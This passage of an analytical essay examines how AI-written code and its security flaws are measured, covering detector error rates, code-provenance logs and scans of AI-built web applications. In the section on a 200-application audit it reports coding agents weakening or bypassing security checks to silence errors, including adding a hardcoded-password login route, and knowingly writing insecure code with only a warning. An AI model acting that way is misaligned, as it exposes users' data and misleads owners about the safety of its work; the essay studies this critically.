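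The paper doesn't report a false positive rate, but these figures imply one. In a test with 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human-written files, the detector would catch 722 of the AI-written ones. At a precision of 71.6%, it would flag about 1,008 files in total, of which about 286 would be human-written. The false positive rate is therefore about 28.6%. At that rate, the detector would flag more than a quarter of the files in a repository with no AI-written code.

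Another reason for doubt is that recall rose from 72.2% to 99.7% when they removed the first stage in one of their own checks. That stage can only add AI labels, so removing it should have lowered recall or left it unchanged. They may also have changed the second stage, for instance by dropping the cautious model from the average, but the paper doesn't explain the result.

### Correcting the flagged share

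The flagged share of a set of files is the sum of two groups, the AI-written files that the detector catches and the human files that it wrongly flags:

```
observed share = recall × true share
               + false positive rate × (1 − true share)
```

Solving for the true share gives:

```
true share = (observed share − false positive rate)
             / (recall − false positive rate)
```

In the invented example near the start, the classifier flagged 13.6% of the 10,000 commits, with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%. The formula gives (13.6 − 10) / (70 − 10), or 6%, which is the true share.

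Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, used the same correction to estimate how much Python code on GitHub AI tools had written. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.964 on test data. They estimated that AI wrote almost none of US contributors' functions in 2020 and 30.1% by December 2024. The 2020 estimate is a useful check because people did not yet have the tools to produce such code, so a faulty correction would probably have given a higher figure.

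Wang and colleagues published the flagged shares without this correction. The right-hand column below shows their figures corrected with the formula, using a recall of 72.2% and a false positive rate of 28.6%. This correction relies on the assumption that the benchmark error rates also hold for the GitHub files.

| Files | Flagged as AI-written | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.43% | 39% |
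| Documentation | 38.64% | 23% |
| Core logic | 34.45% | 13% |
| C | 27.33% | −3% |
| Java | 25.42% | −7% |
| Tests | 22.31% | −14% |
| Configuration and data | 9.65% | −43% |

A share can't be negative, so the assumption must be wrong for at least the last four rows. The detector flagged 9.65% of configuration and data files, so its false positive rate on them can't be much above 9.65%, even if people wrote every one. The error rate evidently depends on the kind of file, so part of the gap between TypeScript and Java may reflect the detector's mistakes rather than programmers' habits.

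The positive figures are no more reliable. The ten languages that Wang and colleagues name in their human benchmark do not include TypeScript, so the benchmark provides no false positive rate for it. The corrected figure for core logic also depends heavily on the assumed false positive rate. It would be 20% if that rate were 25%, and 4% if it were 33%.

The age of the human code adds to the uncertainty. Horikawa and colleagues found that agent commits were easier to distinguish from human commits of 2023 and 2024 than from more recent ones. If recent human files also resemble AI-written files more than the benchmark's human files from 2008 to 2010 do, the benchmark understates the false positive rate for some kinds of code.

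The figures for 2022 are the hardest to believe. Wang and colleagues report that AI's "contribution" stayed between 60% and 68% throughout that year, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of November and Copilot was still new. They then report about 55% for 2023 and 2024 and 65% for 2025, which would mean that the arrival of coding agents made almost no difference. The contribution is much higher than their file figures for the same period, so it may not be the same measure as the share of flagged files. If it is a flagged share, the correction raises the 2022 range to between 72% and 90%, which is even less plausible.

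Wang and colleagues could test their detector with fairly little work by running it on commits from 2019 and 2020 in the same 1,000 repositories. Nearly every flag would be a false positive, so they could calculate a separate false positive rate for each language and kind of file. They acknowledge that several of their main findings depend on the detector's accuracy, but they leave studying the effect of its errors to future work.

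### The 9.6% figure for access control

Wang and colleagues conclude that flaws in AI-written code come mainly from unsafe use of programming interfaces and poor handling of input, not from permission errors. They classify 62.7% of the flaws under input validation and encoding, 20.6% under code quality and risky interfaces, and 9.6% under access control. If the access control figure were reliable, missing authorization would be a fairly small part of the problem.

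The figure depends on which vulnerabilities the detector attributed to AI. Wang and colleagues say that people introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in their sample, which leaves less than 25% for AI. With a false positive rate of 28.6%, the detector would flag more than that even if people had written all of the code. Its error rate on vulnerable code may well be lower than on the benchmark, so this doesn't show that every AI label is wrong, but the published error rates are no reason to think that most of the labels are right.

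Incorrect labels can hide a large difference between AI-written and human-written code. Suppose that AI systems wrote 100 of 1,000 vulnerable pieces of code and people wrote the other 900. At the benchmark's error rates, the detector would flag 72 of the AI-written pieces and 257 of the human-written ones.

| Access control among AI-written flaws | Access control among human-written flaws | Access control among flagged flaws |
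|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 9.7% |
| 8% | 10% | 9.6% |

Access control is far more common among AI-written flaws in the first case and slightly less common in the second, but the flagged results are almost identical. The same mixing could explain why Wang and colleagues found similar median severity scores, 7.0 for the vulnerabilities they attributed to AI and 7.1 for the others.

The 9.6% also seems to describe a selected group of flaws. Wang and colleagues ranked CWE types by the share of files that the detector attributed to AI, and sorted the highest-ranked types into broader categories. A common type such as missing authorization could account for many AI-written flaws without ranking high if people also often write flaws of that type. And because the sample came from vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, it would include few flaws in private, hosted applications.

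The finding is therefore weak evidence about authorization and doesn't establish how often AI tools omit ownership checks.

### Why a missing check has no style

Even a very accurate classifier would have trouble with the flaw in the invoice handler, because the flaw is a missing ownership check. Missing code has no tokens, layout or variable names, so the classifier can only score the code around it. A buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, is in a particular line, and a classifier can at least estimate whether a person or an AI wrote that line.

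Whoever gave the code its style may not have introduced the vulnerability. Suppose a person writes a handler without an authorization check, and an agent later renames the variables and adds comments. The file now resembles AI-written code, so a classifier may attribute the flaw to AI, although the agent only left an existing mistake in place. The classifier may make the opposite error if a person tidies up an agent's faulty handler.

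An agent can also create the flaw by deleting the authorization check. If a person wrote the rest of the handler, a classifier that examines the finished file would find no AI-written code there. A commit classifier has more evidence because the commit contains the deleted line and a message. But the researcher must first find the commit that deleted the check, and tracing methods often fail when a check is missing.

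The repaired version doesn't help much, because the added line has the style of whoever fixed the flaw.

Flaws in row-level security may leave even less to examine, because a database set up through a control panel may have no code in the repository. A record of what the person or agent did at the time would be more useful than analyzing the code's style.

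## Logs kept by coding tools and employers

An editor or coding agent can record who wrote each piece of code as it is written, so nobody has to infer this later from a signature or from style. These logs could settle many questions of authorship, but they are less helpful when the vulnerability is a missing authorization check, because there is no code to attribute. The companies that hold the logs also seldom let outsiders see them.

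### What the tools can record

A completion tool can log each suggestion it shows, whether the developer accepted it, and how many characters it inserted. An agent's log can hold much more, including the developer's request, the model's name, every file edited and every command run. For the invoice handler, that log could show whether the developer asked for an ownership check and whether the agent ever wrote one.

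However, a log of what a tool generated doesn't show what ended up in the program. In July 2025, two developers started Git AI, an open-source tool that records who wrote each line. According to Git AI's *About Us*, the dashboards for Cursor, Claude Code and Copilot showed them what the tools had generated, but not what developers had committed or what was still in use weeks later. The two were promoting their own tool, but any log that stops when the developer accepts the code does have this gap.

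### One suggestion, from acceptance to merge

Suppose a completion tool proposes the four-line invoice handler and the developer accepts it. The tool logs 121 characters, not counting line breaks. The developer then renames `number` to `invoice_id`, and the team's code formatter shortens each indent from four spaces to two.

| Stage | Suggested characters that remain | Lines exactly as suggested |
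|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 121 of 121 (100%) | 4 of 4 |
| After the renaming | 109 of 121 (90%) | 2 of 4 |
| After the reformatting | 103 of 121 (85%) | 0 of 4 |

By a count of surviving characters, the handler is still mostly AI-written. By a search for identical lines, none of it is.

The link can break again when the developer merges the code. Git computes a commit's ID from its contents and history, so a rebase, which replays commits on top of a newer version of the project, gives them new IDs. A squash merge also creates a new commit. If the tool's log contains only the original ID, it points to a commit that isn't on the main branch. When Alice finds the flaw months later, `git blame` will show her the new commit, which has nothing connecting it to the log.

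If the tool suggested an ownership check and the developer deleted it before committing the code, only a log that kept the original suggestion would show that the tool had included the check.

### Agent Trace

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), still a request for comments at version 0.1.0, proposes a common format for recording AI contributions line by line. Each record lists files and ranges of lines, and can label a range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code.

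To find out who wrote a line, an investigator runs `git blame` on it, then looks up the record for the commit it returns. Like SZZ, this search stops at the latest edit, even if that edit only renamed a variable. A record can also include a hash, a short code computed from the text, which lets software recognize lines that have moved. But any change to the text, including a new variable name, produces a different hash.

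Cursor leaves storage and the handling of rebases to whoever implements the format. In git, a record identifies the code by a commit ID, which a rebase changes. Cursor notes that Jujutsu, another version-control system, has change IDs that stay the same through a rebase. The field for the commit is optional anyway, although the line numbers mean little without it. (The format has other rough edges. Cursor's sample records give their version as 0.1.0, which its own rule for that field doesn't allow.)

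The format also handles deletions poorly. Cursor counts a deletion as a contribution, but a range has to give line numbers in the recorded version of the file, and deleted code, such as an ownership check, has none there.

Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel, Google's Jules team and Git AI among the format's supporters. In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) placed the format in the consultancy's "Assess" category and reported early interest from teams. Toolmakers' support doesn't show how many repositories contain such records.

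### Git AI

Git AI already keeps line-level records. Each time a supported agent edits a file or runs a command, Git AI compares the code with its previous state and marks the new lines as AI-written. It marks changes that the developer makes between the agent's runs as human. When the developer commits, it saves the result in a git note, an attachment that leaves the commit message alone. If one agent session wrote most of the invoice handler and another rewrote the query, the note would contain something like this:

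```
invoices.py
  session_1 1-2,4
  session_2 3
```

The note also gives each session's agent, model and human author, with a link to the full session.

The records also cover files that an agent creates by running a command. Git AI's *Changelog* gives the example of a database migration, a script that changes a database's structure. If a migration created the invoice table without row-level security, an investigator could therefore trace it to a particular session. A table that the developer created in a control panel would still have no lines of code to trace.

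Git AI rewrites its notes after rebases and squash merges. For a rebase, it goes through the new commits in order and matches their lines to the original sessions; for a squash merge, it combines the old records. The documentation lists some gaps, including files moved with `git mv`.

According to Git AI's changelog, several teams found that squash merges, rebases or pull requests from copies of a repository had dropped or misattributed records. Copilot's command-line tool, Codex and Cursor also renamed their editing actions, and each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI's developers adapted to it. The developers have fixed these faults and now test the software with random sequences of history changes. Even so, a researcher who treats every unmarked line as human-written could misclassify AI-generated code, as can happen with unsigned commits.

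According to its website, Git AI is now part of OpenAI, which makes Codex. Anyone using Git AI's records to compare Codex with its competitors would want an independent test of their accuracy, though the ownership isn't evidence of bias.

### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

The Linux kernel's developers chose a much simpler record. In a policy published with Linux 7.0, they asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to the message of any patch made with AI help, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The line originally named the tool and the model version.

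In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the Linux kernel's `Assisted-by` tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`. He argued that model names gave AI companies free advertising and added little useful information (Corbet, 2026, *Coding-assistants*). By August the *AI Coding Assistants* page in the development version of the kernel documentation had the shorter form. Without model names, the tag is less useful to researchers who want to compare tools.

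The line covers a whole patch and doesn't show what the AI did. Konstantin Ryabitsev, another kernel developer, has been experimenting with a version that lists uses such as design, code generation and tests, but he didn't ask for it to become the rule.

Some developers wanted to drop the requirement. In an exchange quoted by Stoakes (2026), Jeff Layton argued that not everyone followed it and that the resulting data were "flawed at best". The senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman objected that he used the line to decide how to review a patch. Vlastimil Babka, quoted by Pinchart (2026), thought enforcement was impossible because a contributor could deny using AI. He thought honest contributors would then face extra scrutiny and stop disclosing. Laurent Pinchart replied that contributors who hid their AI use would lose other developers' trust, and he hoped most would follow the rule.

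Babka's argument seems stronger to me as a prediction about the data, whatever its merits as policy. Corbet also reported that at least one maintainer was deleting the lines before applying patches, so even honest disclosures might be missing from the kernel's history.

| Record | What it covers | Where it is | After a rebase | After a squash merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of accepted suggestions | One suggestion | With the tool's vendor, the employer or the developer | Loses its link if it relies on the old commit ID | Same |
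| Agent Trace | Ranges of lines | Up to the implementer | Up to the implementer | Up to the implementer |
| Git AI | Ranges of lines, by agent session | Git notes or a hosted store | Git AI rewrites the record, with some past failures | Same |
| Linux "Assisted-by" line | A whole patch | Commit message | Normally survives | Survives if the new message includes it |

### Apiiro's tenfold increase

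The security company Apiiro can examine private code that academic researchers rarely see. Its *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) covers tens of thousands of repositories and several thousand developers at Fortune 50 companies. It reports that AI-assisted developers made three to four times as many commits as colleagues who didn't use AI, and AI-assisted teams produced ten times as many security findings.

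Apiiro doesn't explain which developers it counted as AI-assisted. The group could include everyone with a license for a coding assistant, or only those who used one regularly. Under the broader definition, a faulty invoice handler that a licensed developer wrote by hand would count among the AI group's findings.

The report also uses "10×" for a change over time. According to the report, AI-generated code was adding more than 10,000 findings a month by June 2025, ten times the number in December 2024. Growth in the number of developers using AI could explain that increase without the code getting any worse. For example, if 200 developers used AI in December and 2,000 in June, and each produced five findings a month, the total would rise from 1,000 to 10,000.

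At face value, ten times the findings from three to four times the commits is about 2.5 to 3.3 times as many findings per commit. This estimate is rough because one figure is for teams and the other is for developers. Apiiro also found that AI-assisted developers submitted larger pull requests. If their commits were larger too, the gap per line of code would be smaller.

Apiiro's findings cover open-source dependencies, insecure code, exposed credentials and cloud settings, so an outdated library could count in the same total as a missing ownership check. Apiiro doesn't say whether anyone confirmed the findings or how many were false alarms, which are a particular concern with reports of missing authorization.

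Apiiro gives no separate count of authorization flaws. Its closest figure is a 322% rise in "privilege escalation paths", which would put them at 4.2 times their starting level. If that rise and the tenfold rise in findings describe the same comparison, privilege escalation's share of the findings fell to about 42% of its earlier level. Apiiro also reports that logic bugs fell by more than 60%. The report doesn't define its categories, so a missing ownership check could reasonably count as a logic bug, a design flaw or a privilege escalation path.

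An earlier Apiiro article, *Faster code, greater risks* (Nussbaum, 2025), reports a tenfold rise over the previous year in repositories containing APIs "with missing authorization and input validation". (An API is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs.) The article doesn't separate the two weaknesses. It links the rise to AI only because more developers were adopting AI assistants at the same time, and it doesn't compare AI-written APIs with human-written ones.

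The September report ends by recommending that companies buy Apiiro's "AI AppSec Agent" to find and fix such flaws, so Apiiro profits if readers believe the tenfold figure. The figure may still be right, but Apiiro hasn't published the data or enough of the method for anyone else to check it.

A stronger study would match a coding tool's own logs to confirmed security defects. Apiiro doesn't claim to have done this. Horikawa and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Ghaleb, and the Vibe Security Radar researchers didn't do it either, because they worked from public code and its history.

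### Company figures for AI-written code

Some AI companies publish the share of their own code that AI writes, but these figures are a poor denominator for AI-caused flaws because they measure different things. In a 2024 post about AI in its software engineering, Google defined its share for code completion as the characters developers accepted from AI suggestions, divided by the total of those characters and the ones developers typed. That total excluded pasted text. Anthropic reports the share of its merged code that Claude wrote.

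The two measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical week of work shows. Developers accept 60,000 characters from a completion tool, type 40,000 and paste 50,000 from older human-written code. Before merging, they delete half of the AI-written characters and keep everything else.

| Measure | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted characters, as in Google's definition | 60,000 / (60,000 + 40,000) | 60% |
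| Characters in the merged code | 30,000 / (30,000 + 40,000 + 50,000) | 25% |

The work is the same in both rows. According to Git AI, counting lines as tools insert them tends to overstate how much AI-written code a project contains. The AI-written share of merged code also depends on how the company counts edited lines.

Neither share gives the number of places, such as invoice handlers, where an application needs an ownership check. AI tools might write 60% of the characters in a company's code, but mostly in tests and page layouts, while people write the code that controls access. The 60% figure would then greatly overstate AI's share of the access checks.

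### Who holds the logs

Depending on the tool, logs may be stored by the vendor, by the employer or on the developer's computer. Git AI's line records normally travel with the repository, so anyone can read them if an open-source project publishes its notes. The notes for a private application stay private along with its code. Full sessions are separate from these records, and on Git AI's platform only the person who created a session can read its raw transcript. An investigator might therefore know which session produced the invoice handler but not be able to see what the developer asked for.

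There are good reasons to keep transcripts private. Developers may paste customers' records, passwords or unreleased plans into a request. The logs also show how individual employees work, and Git AI now offers dashboards for each engineer and team. Removing names from the logs wouldn't always make them anonymous, because the commit attached to a session usually names its author.

Companies also have to consider lawsuits. A log might show that an agent warned about the missing ownership check and the developer told it to continue, or that nobody reviewed the handler before customers used it. A customer whose invoices leaked could use either fact as evidence of negligence. The toolmaker also has reason to be cautious, since the log might show that its agent deleted a working check. Both companies can still publish a favorable figure, such as the share of code that AI wrote, without releasing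 the records that would let outsiders recalculate it.

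## Scans of applications built on AI platforms

Outsiders rarely see a coding tool's logs, but anyone can see the address where an application runs. If the invoice application is on an AI app builder's domain, an AI system probably wrote most of it. Security researchers have used such addresses to find and test thousands of AI-built applications, often without seeing source code. Their samples include many privately owned applications of the kind that CVE records leave out.

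### Hosting as evidence of authorship

Lovable and Base44 generate an application from written requests and publish it at an address on the service's domain. People mostly choose these services to avoid writing code, so such an address is strong evidence that AI wrote the application. An owner can hide the address by moving the application to their own domain, but other traces may remain. Pages made with Lovable can list Lovable as the author in a line of HTML that browsers don't display. Deng and colleagues searched for that line when they collected repositories.

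Even so, the address can't show who wrote a particular faulty line, and it is weaker evidence of AI authorship on services that also host conventional software. Netlify publishes websites regardless of how their owners made them, and Replit offered an online editor for hand-written code long before it added an AI agent.

Scans of app-building platforms' domains miss applications that people build with Claude Code and host on ordinary rented servers. The results therefore describe applications made by the platforms' customers, many of whom aren't programmers, and may not apply to AI-written code in general.

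### Testing from outside and reading the source

Suppose the invoice application runs on Lovable and keeps its data in Supabase, so the browser queries the database directly. When customer 7 opens the invoice page, the browser sends the first request below. A tester changes it to the second:

```
/rest/v1/invoices?select=number,total&owner_id=eq.7
/rest/v1/invoices?select=*
```

The original request is for two columns of customer 7's invoices, and the altered one is for every column of every invoice. Without a row-level security rule, the database returns every requested row. A correct rule limits the result to rows the requester may read, so a visitor without an account gets none.

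The test takes seconds and checks the live database, including any settings that someone changed in a control panel. But if the application has no invoices yet, an unprotected invoice table returns nothing, just as a protected one would. If rows do come back, the tester still has to judge whether they were private, because some tables, such as one of published product reviews, should be public.

A tester without an account also can't find the flaw that let Alice open Bob's invoice, because she had to log in first. An auditor with the source code can read the handler and see that it has no ownership check. But the repository may not include the live database's settings, so the auditor could miss flaws there.

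| Flaw in the invoice application | Test from outside, without an account | Source audit |
|---|---|---|
| Any visitor can read the invoice table | Visible if the table has rows | Visible if the repository contains the database rules |
| One customer can read another's invoice | Hidden | Visible |
| The owner switched off row-level security in a control panel | Visible if the table has rows | Hidden, unless the auditor also tests the live site |
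| A page has no login | Visible, but the owner may want it public | Visible, with the same doubt |

### The scan behind CVE-2025-48757

Matt Palmer worked in developer relations at Replit, which competes with Lovable. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) writes that on March 20, 2025, he was looking at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. By changing one query, he obtained the site's whole user table, with about 500 email addresses.

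He and a colleague, Kody Low, then checked the projects on Launched, a showcase for Lovable-built sites. They got the list by altering a request to the showcase, which also lacked row-level security. Their script opened each project's home page, recorded the requests the page sent to outside services, and changed each request to ask for all the data. It flagged 303 endpoints (the addresses that answer such requests) in 170 of the 1,645 projects, or 10.3%.

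The script probably missed many flaws, because it never logged in or went beyond the home page. It may also have raised some false alarms. Palmer gives examples of private data he saw, but doesn't describe checking that all 170 projects exposed any. Three of the six endpoints he lists as examples are functions, such as one that returns a Google Maps token. Row-level security governs tables, so such a function needs its own check. The 303 endpoints therefore don't all have the same flaw.

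The showcase is not a random sample of Lovable's applications either. Palmer presumed that its projects were relatively polished, so 10.3% may underestimate the rate for Lovable as a whole. But it could also be an overestimate, because an application can only leak data it stores, and showcased projects may be more likely to store users' data than the abandoned experiments that presumably make up much of the rest.

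Most of what is public about Lovable's response comes from Palmer. He writes that the company denied the problem on Twitter, then deleted its posts and took Linkable down for a time. It confirmed receipt of his email on March 24 but never addressed its contents. On April 14 an engineer at the software company Palantir independently posted about the same weakness, and Palmer gave Lovable 45 days before he would publish.

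On April 24 Lovable released a security scan for its users' projects. Palmer objected that it checked only whether a table had any row-level security rule, and not whether the rule was right. The following rule would pass such a check:

```sql
create policy "read invoices" on invoices
  for select using (true);
```

The condition `true` holds for every row, so everyone can read every invoice. A correct rule would use `owner_id = auth.uid()`, which checks that the logged-in user owns the invoice.

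Palmer tested Linkable again on May 24. The rules now seemed to work for logged-in users, but when he removed the login information from his request, the database let him read everything. He could also add a record marked as paid without paying. He published the CVE on May 29.

Lovable disputes the CVE entry on the grounds that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application", according to a note in the CVE record reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The note doesn't deny that outsiders could read the tables. Palmer's employer had an obvious interest in the story, but the Palantir engineer's post provides some independent support for the technical finding.

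The record classifies the flaw as CWE-863 (incorrect authorization). Palmer's disclosure to Lovable had proposed three other CWE numbers, including CWE-732 (wrongly assigned permissions). A search for CWE-862 alone would miss this case under either classification.

### Wider scans of the same kind

The security company Escape collected its sample from the same showcase and several other places, including Reddit discussions and Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Escape's *Methodology* describes about 4,000 Lovable applications, 449 from Create.xyz, 159 from Base44 and smaller numbers from other builders. Escape tested 5,600 applications in total and reported more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets and 175 cases of exposed personal data.

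Escape's scanner extracted keys and database addresses from the code each site sends to browsers, then queried the databases it found. Some sites had exposed a Supabase service key, which gives its holder far more access than the key Supabase intends to be public. The 2,000 vulnerabilities are not all authorization flaws, because Escape's critical weaknesses include exposed tokens and misconfigured APIs as well as missing row-level security.

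The share of applications with vulnerabilities also can't be calculated from the total, because one application can have many. The average of about 0.36 per application could mean that a third of them had one each or that a few had dozens. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* puts the number of applications in Escape's scan at 1,400, which would make the average four times as high, but Escape's own figure of 5,600 is the better one to use.

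Escape calls its results a lower bound because it ran only tests that could not damage a site. That is reasonable for the applications it tested, as long as false alarms are rare. Escape repeated suspicious requests automatically but checked only a subset of the findings by hand. The results are not a lower bound for AI-built applications in general, because the sample favors sites that their owners promote and excludes those Escape could recognize as educational or health-related, where leaks might be especially serious.

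A scan's headline rate depends heavily on what it counts. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) covers Supabase applications built with Lovable, Replit and similar tools. The 98% is the share with at least one finding of any kind, and about half of the 6,185 findings were low-severity or informational. Only 173 applications (16%) had a critical finding. That is fairly close to Palmer's 10.3%, though Symbiotic's critical findings may not all be authorization flaws.

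### Red Access and its two denominators

In May 2026 the Israeli security company Red Access reported finding about 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. It singled out about 5,000 of them, and press accounts differ in how they describe this group. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), they contained sensitive corporate data. Futurism reported that they had almost no security and that 40% exposed sensitive data. TechTarget described them as applications built for corporate purposes, 40% of which contained sensitive data.

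Red Access's contributed article in The Hacker News (2026) supports TechTarget's version. Roughly 5,000 of the assets "looked corporate", and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive corporate, operational or personal data without basic access controls.

| Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 of 5,000 | 40% | Corporate-looking assets that exposed sensitive data |
| 2,000 of 380,000 | 0.5% | Known corporate exposures among all the public assets found |

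Both percentages are arithmetically correct, but neither is the rate of authorization flaws in AI-built applications. The 40% is probably too high for corporate applications. A company's dashboard is easy to recognize as corporate if it displays invoices and customer names, but hard if it shows visitors only a login page. If Red Access recognized applications by what they displayed, it would have missed many of the protected ones.

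The 0.5% figure has the opposite problem, because calculating it this way assumes that none of the other 375,000 assets exposed anything private. Red Access does not report how many of them did. Axios mentions a personal application with a couple's hotel and restaurant bookings in Belgium, which presumably did not look corporate. An "asset" also may not be a whole application.

There is good evidence that some of the exposures were real. Axios's reporters opened several of the applications, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another with a British cabinet supplier's complete customer service conversations. Some had gone offline by the time Axios published, after the companies learned of them. However, the total of 2,000 is Red Access's own count, and the company sells a product that monitors what employees do in web browsers.

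### An audit of 200 applications

Deng and colleagues did the most thorough of these studies. They started from code repositories instead of web addresses and kept only applications whose commit signatures indicated that AI had written almost all of the code. These signatures can be wrong or missing.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Repositories with traces of Claude Code or Lovable | 74,800 |
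| Applications that passed filters for size and documentation | 38,078 |
| AI made the first commit and at least 90% of the commits and lines | 9,041 |
| Web applications | 8,695 |
| Web applications that were live on the internet | 984 |
| Random sample for the audit | 200 |

The researchers audited each of the 200 applications four times, using two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each with two different sets of security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. After merging the duplicates and discarding flaws that AI had not introduced, the researchers had 2,125 candidates.

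Another agent then tried to trace how an attacker could exploit each candidate and sent harmless test requests to the live site, which left 1,287 candidates. Two authors independently examined these and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. Nearly half of the merged candidates failed these checks, so a count taken directly from an AI auditor's reports could be far too high.

To check for missed flaws, two outside experts reviewed 20 of the repositories without seeing the earlier results. They found none. The method detected 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop that OWASP maintains for training.

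Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities (28.6%), and 128 of the 200 applications (64%) had at least one. The researchers rated 268 of the 339 as high or critical. Of the 339, 261 were in server code, where a missing ownership check like the one in the invoice handler would be. Another 77 were in code that runs in the browser, and one was in a configuration file. The paper doesn't report how many were missing ownership checks, and OWASP's category also covers other flaws.

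Because the researchers drew the 200 at random, the 64% should be within about six percentage points of the figure for all 984 live applications. It is harder to extend to other applications, because all the code was public and the 90% rule excluded applications that people had substantially reworked, perhaps fixing flaws in the process. The results for Claude Code and Lovable were similar, which is some evidence that the findings don't depend on one product.

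### Why 10% and 64% do not conflict

Palmer's script looked for data that any visitor could request from a home page. Deng and colleagues looked for any broken access control anywhere in an application. Both figures could be correct even for a single set of applications, as an invented set of 1,000 shows:

| Most exposed access-control flaw | Applications | Home-page script | Source audit |
|---|---|---|---|
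| The home page queries an open table | 100 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Only inner pages query an open table | 180 | Missed | Flagged |
| A handler behind the login lacks an ownership check | 360 | Missed | Flagged |
| None | 360 | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Share flagged | | 10% | 64% |

The increase from 10% to 64% doesn't show that AI-built applications became less secure, because the samples were different. Palmer tested Lovable projects in March 2025, while Deng and colleagues studied a mix of Lovable and Claude Code applications more than a year later. Palmer's 1,645 projects may also have included simple pages with no private data, which would have lowered his percentage.

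Palmer's figure measures only what strangers can take without an account. It would be a poor estimate of how many applications have any authorization flaw, since most such flaws could be reachable only by logged-in users.

### Generated code, platform defaults and owners' choices

Suppose a visitor can read every invoice in an application made with an AI app builder. There are at least three possible reasons. The AI agent may have left the row-level security rule out of the database script it wrote. The platform may publish applications, or create tables, with open default settings that nobody changed. Or the owner may have made the page public on purpose, perhaps as a demonstration with invented invoices.

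A tester gets the same reply whether the AI agent left an access rule out of its script, the platform's defaults exposed the page, or the owner wanted the page to be public. Only the missing rule is a flaw in AI-written code. The platform's engineers choose its defaults, which would equally affect a person who wrote their own code there. If the owner wanted the page to be public, there may be no flaw at all.

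The causes can also combine. Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, blames insufficient default policies and rules that don't match what the application is supposed to do. In his first email to Lovable, he suggested that its generated code sent queries that were safe only with row-level security, which users had never set up on the databases they connected. Escape also says that Supabase's default rules are permissive to make development easier. On this account, the generated query might be reasonable, and data leaks because nobody supplied the rule it relied on.

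Deng and colleagues had the code and its history, so they could learn more about what caused the vulnerabilities. They attributed 100 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities, mostly in access control, to an agent weakening or bypassing a security check to make a visible error go away. In one case, an agent responded to a Supabase login error by adding a second login route with a fixed password. They attributed another 72 to security steps the agent had left to the user, such as keeping secret files out of a public repository.

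They kept only flaws that they could trace to an AI's commit, and a setting that someone changed in a control panel has no commit. Their method would therefore have excluded many of the cases that Lovable describes as the customer's responsibility, so their finding of only one access-control flaw in a configuration file doesn't show that settings hardly matter.

The platforms made a similar argument in reply to Red Access. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Axios that users choose whether an application is public and can change this with one click. Base44 spokesperson Blake Brodie compared a public application to any public web page and said that owners had deliberately published two of the applications in question. Base44 and Lovable also complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate.

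A public application is not in itself a flaw, and a researcher who counted every page without a login as one would overstate the problem. But the hospital application in Axios's report contained summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, and it's hard to believe that anyone meant to publish those.

A setting is also a weak sign of what an owner wants if the owner never noticed it. Red Access's researchers told Axios that some of the tools made applications public unless users changed the setting. Row-level security is even harder to notice. Palmer could still read a table on the site Linkable two months after reporting it, and he says a Lovable employee actively maintained the site. If that is true, Lovable's own staff had got wrong something the company expected its customers to manage.

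Agents don't reliably make up for what users don't know. In the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, agents reproduced the original flaw in 434 of 1,680 runs across all models and prompts. In 90 of those, the agent recognized the risk but produced the insecure code anyway, often adding a warning or comment instead of a fix. A warning is little help to an owner who can't read code, though it may protect the platform in a dispute.

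Even if this argument is right, it concerns who is responsible for a flaw, not who wrote the code. A customer can be contractually responsible for a table that an AI agent created without an access rule, but a count of flaws in AI-written code should still include that table.

If a platform changed a default setting on a known date, researchers could measure the effect by comparing applications created in the weeks before and after, as long as the same AI model was writing the code. If the share of open databases fell sharply, the new default would be the likely cause. Palmer's scan could have served as a baseline for Lovable's changes in April 2025, but he reports retesting only Linkable.

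### The missing comparison with human-built applications

Palmer, Escape, Symbiotic, Red Access and Deng and colleagues drew their samples from AI-built applications or from platforms that offer AI building, so their figures can't show whether human-built applications do any better. People also write Supabase applications by hand, and some of them forget row-level security. If Palmer's script had flagged 10% of the hand-written applications as well, his result would be evidence about Supabase's users in general rather than about AI.

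Deng and colleagues print a figure that looks like the missing comparison. Beside each of their percentages is the share of applications in which OWASP's data show the same category of flaw. They warn against comparing the two directly, and the other categories in their table help to show why:

| Category | AI-built applications audited | OWASP's figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 64.0% | 3.74% | 17 |
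| Injection | 54.0% | 3.08% | 18 |
| Authentication failures | 51.5% | 2.92% | 18 |
| Security logging failures | 28.5% | 3.91% | 7 |
| Supply chain failures | 28.0% | 5.72% | 5 |
| Data integrity failures | 6.0% | 2.75% | 2 |

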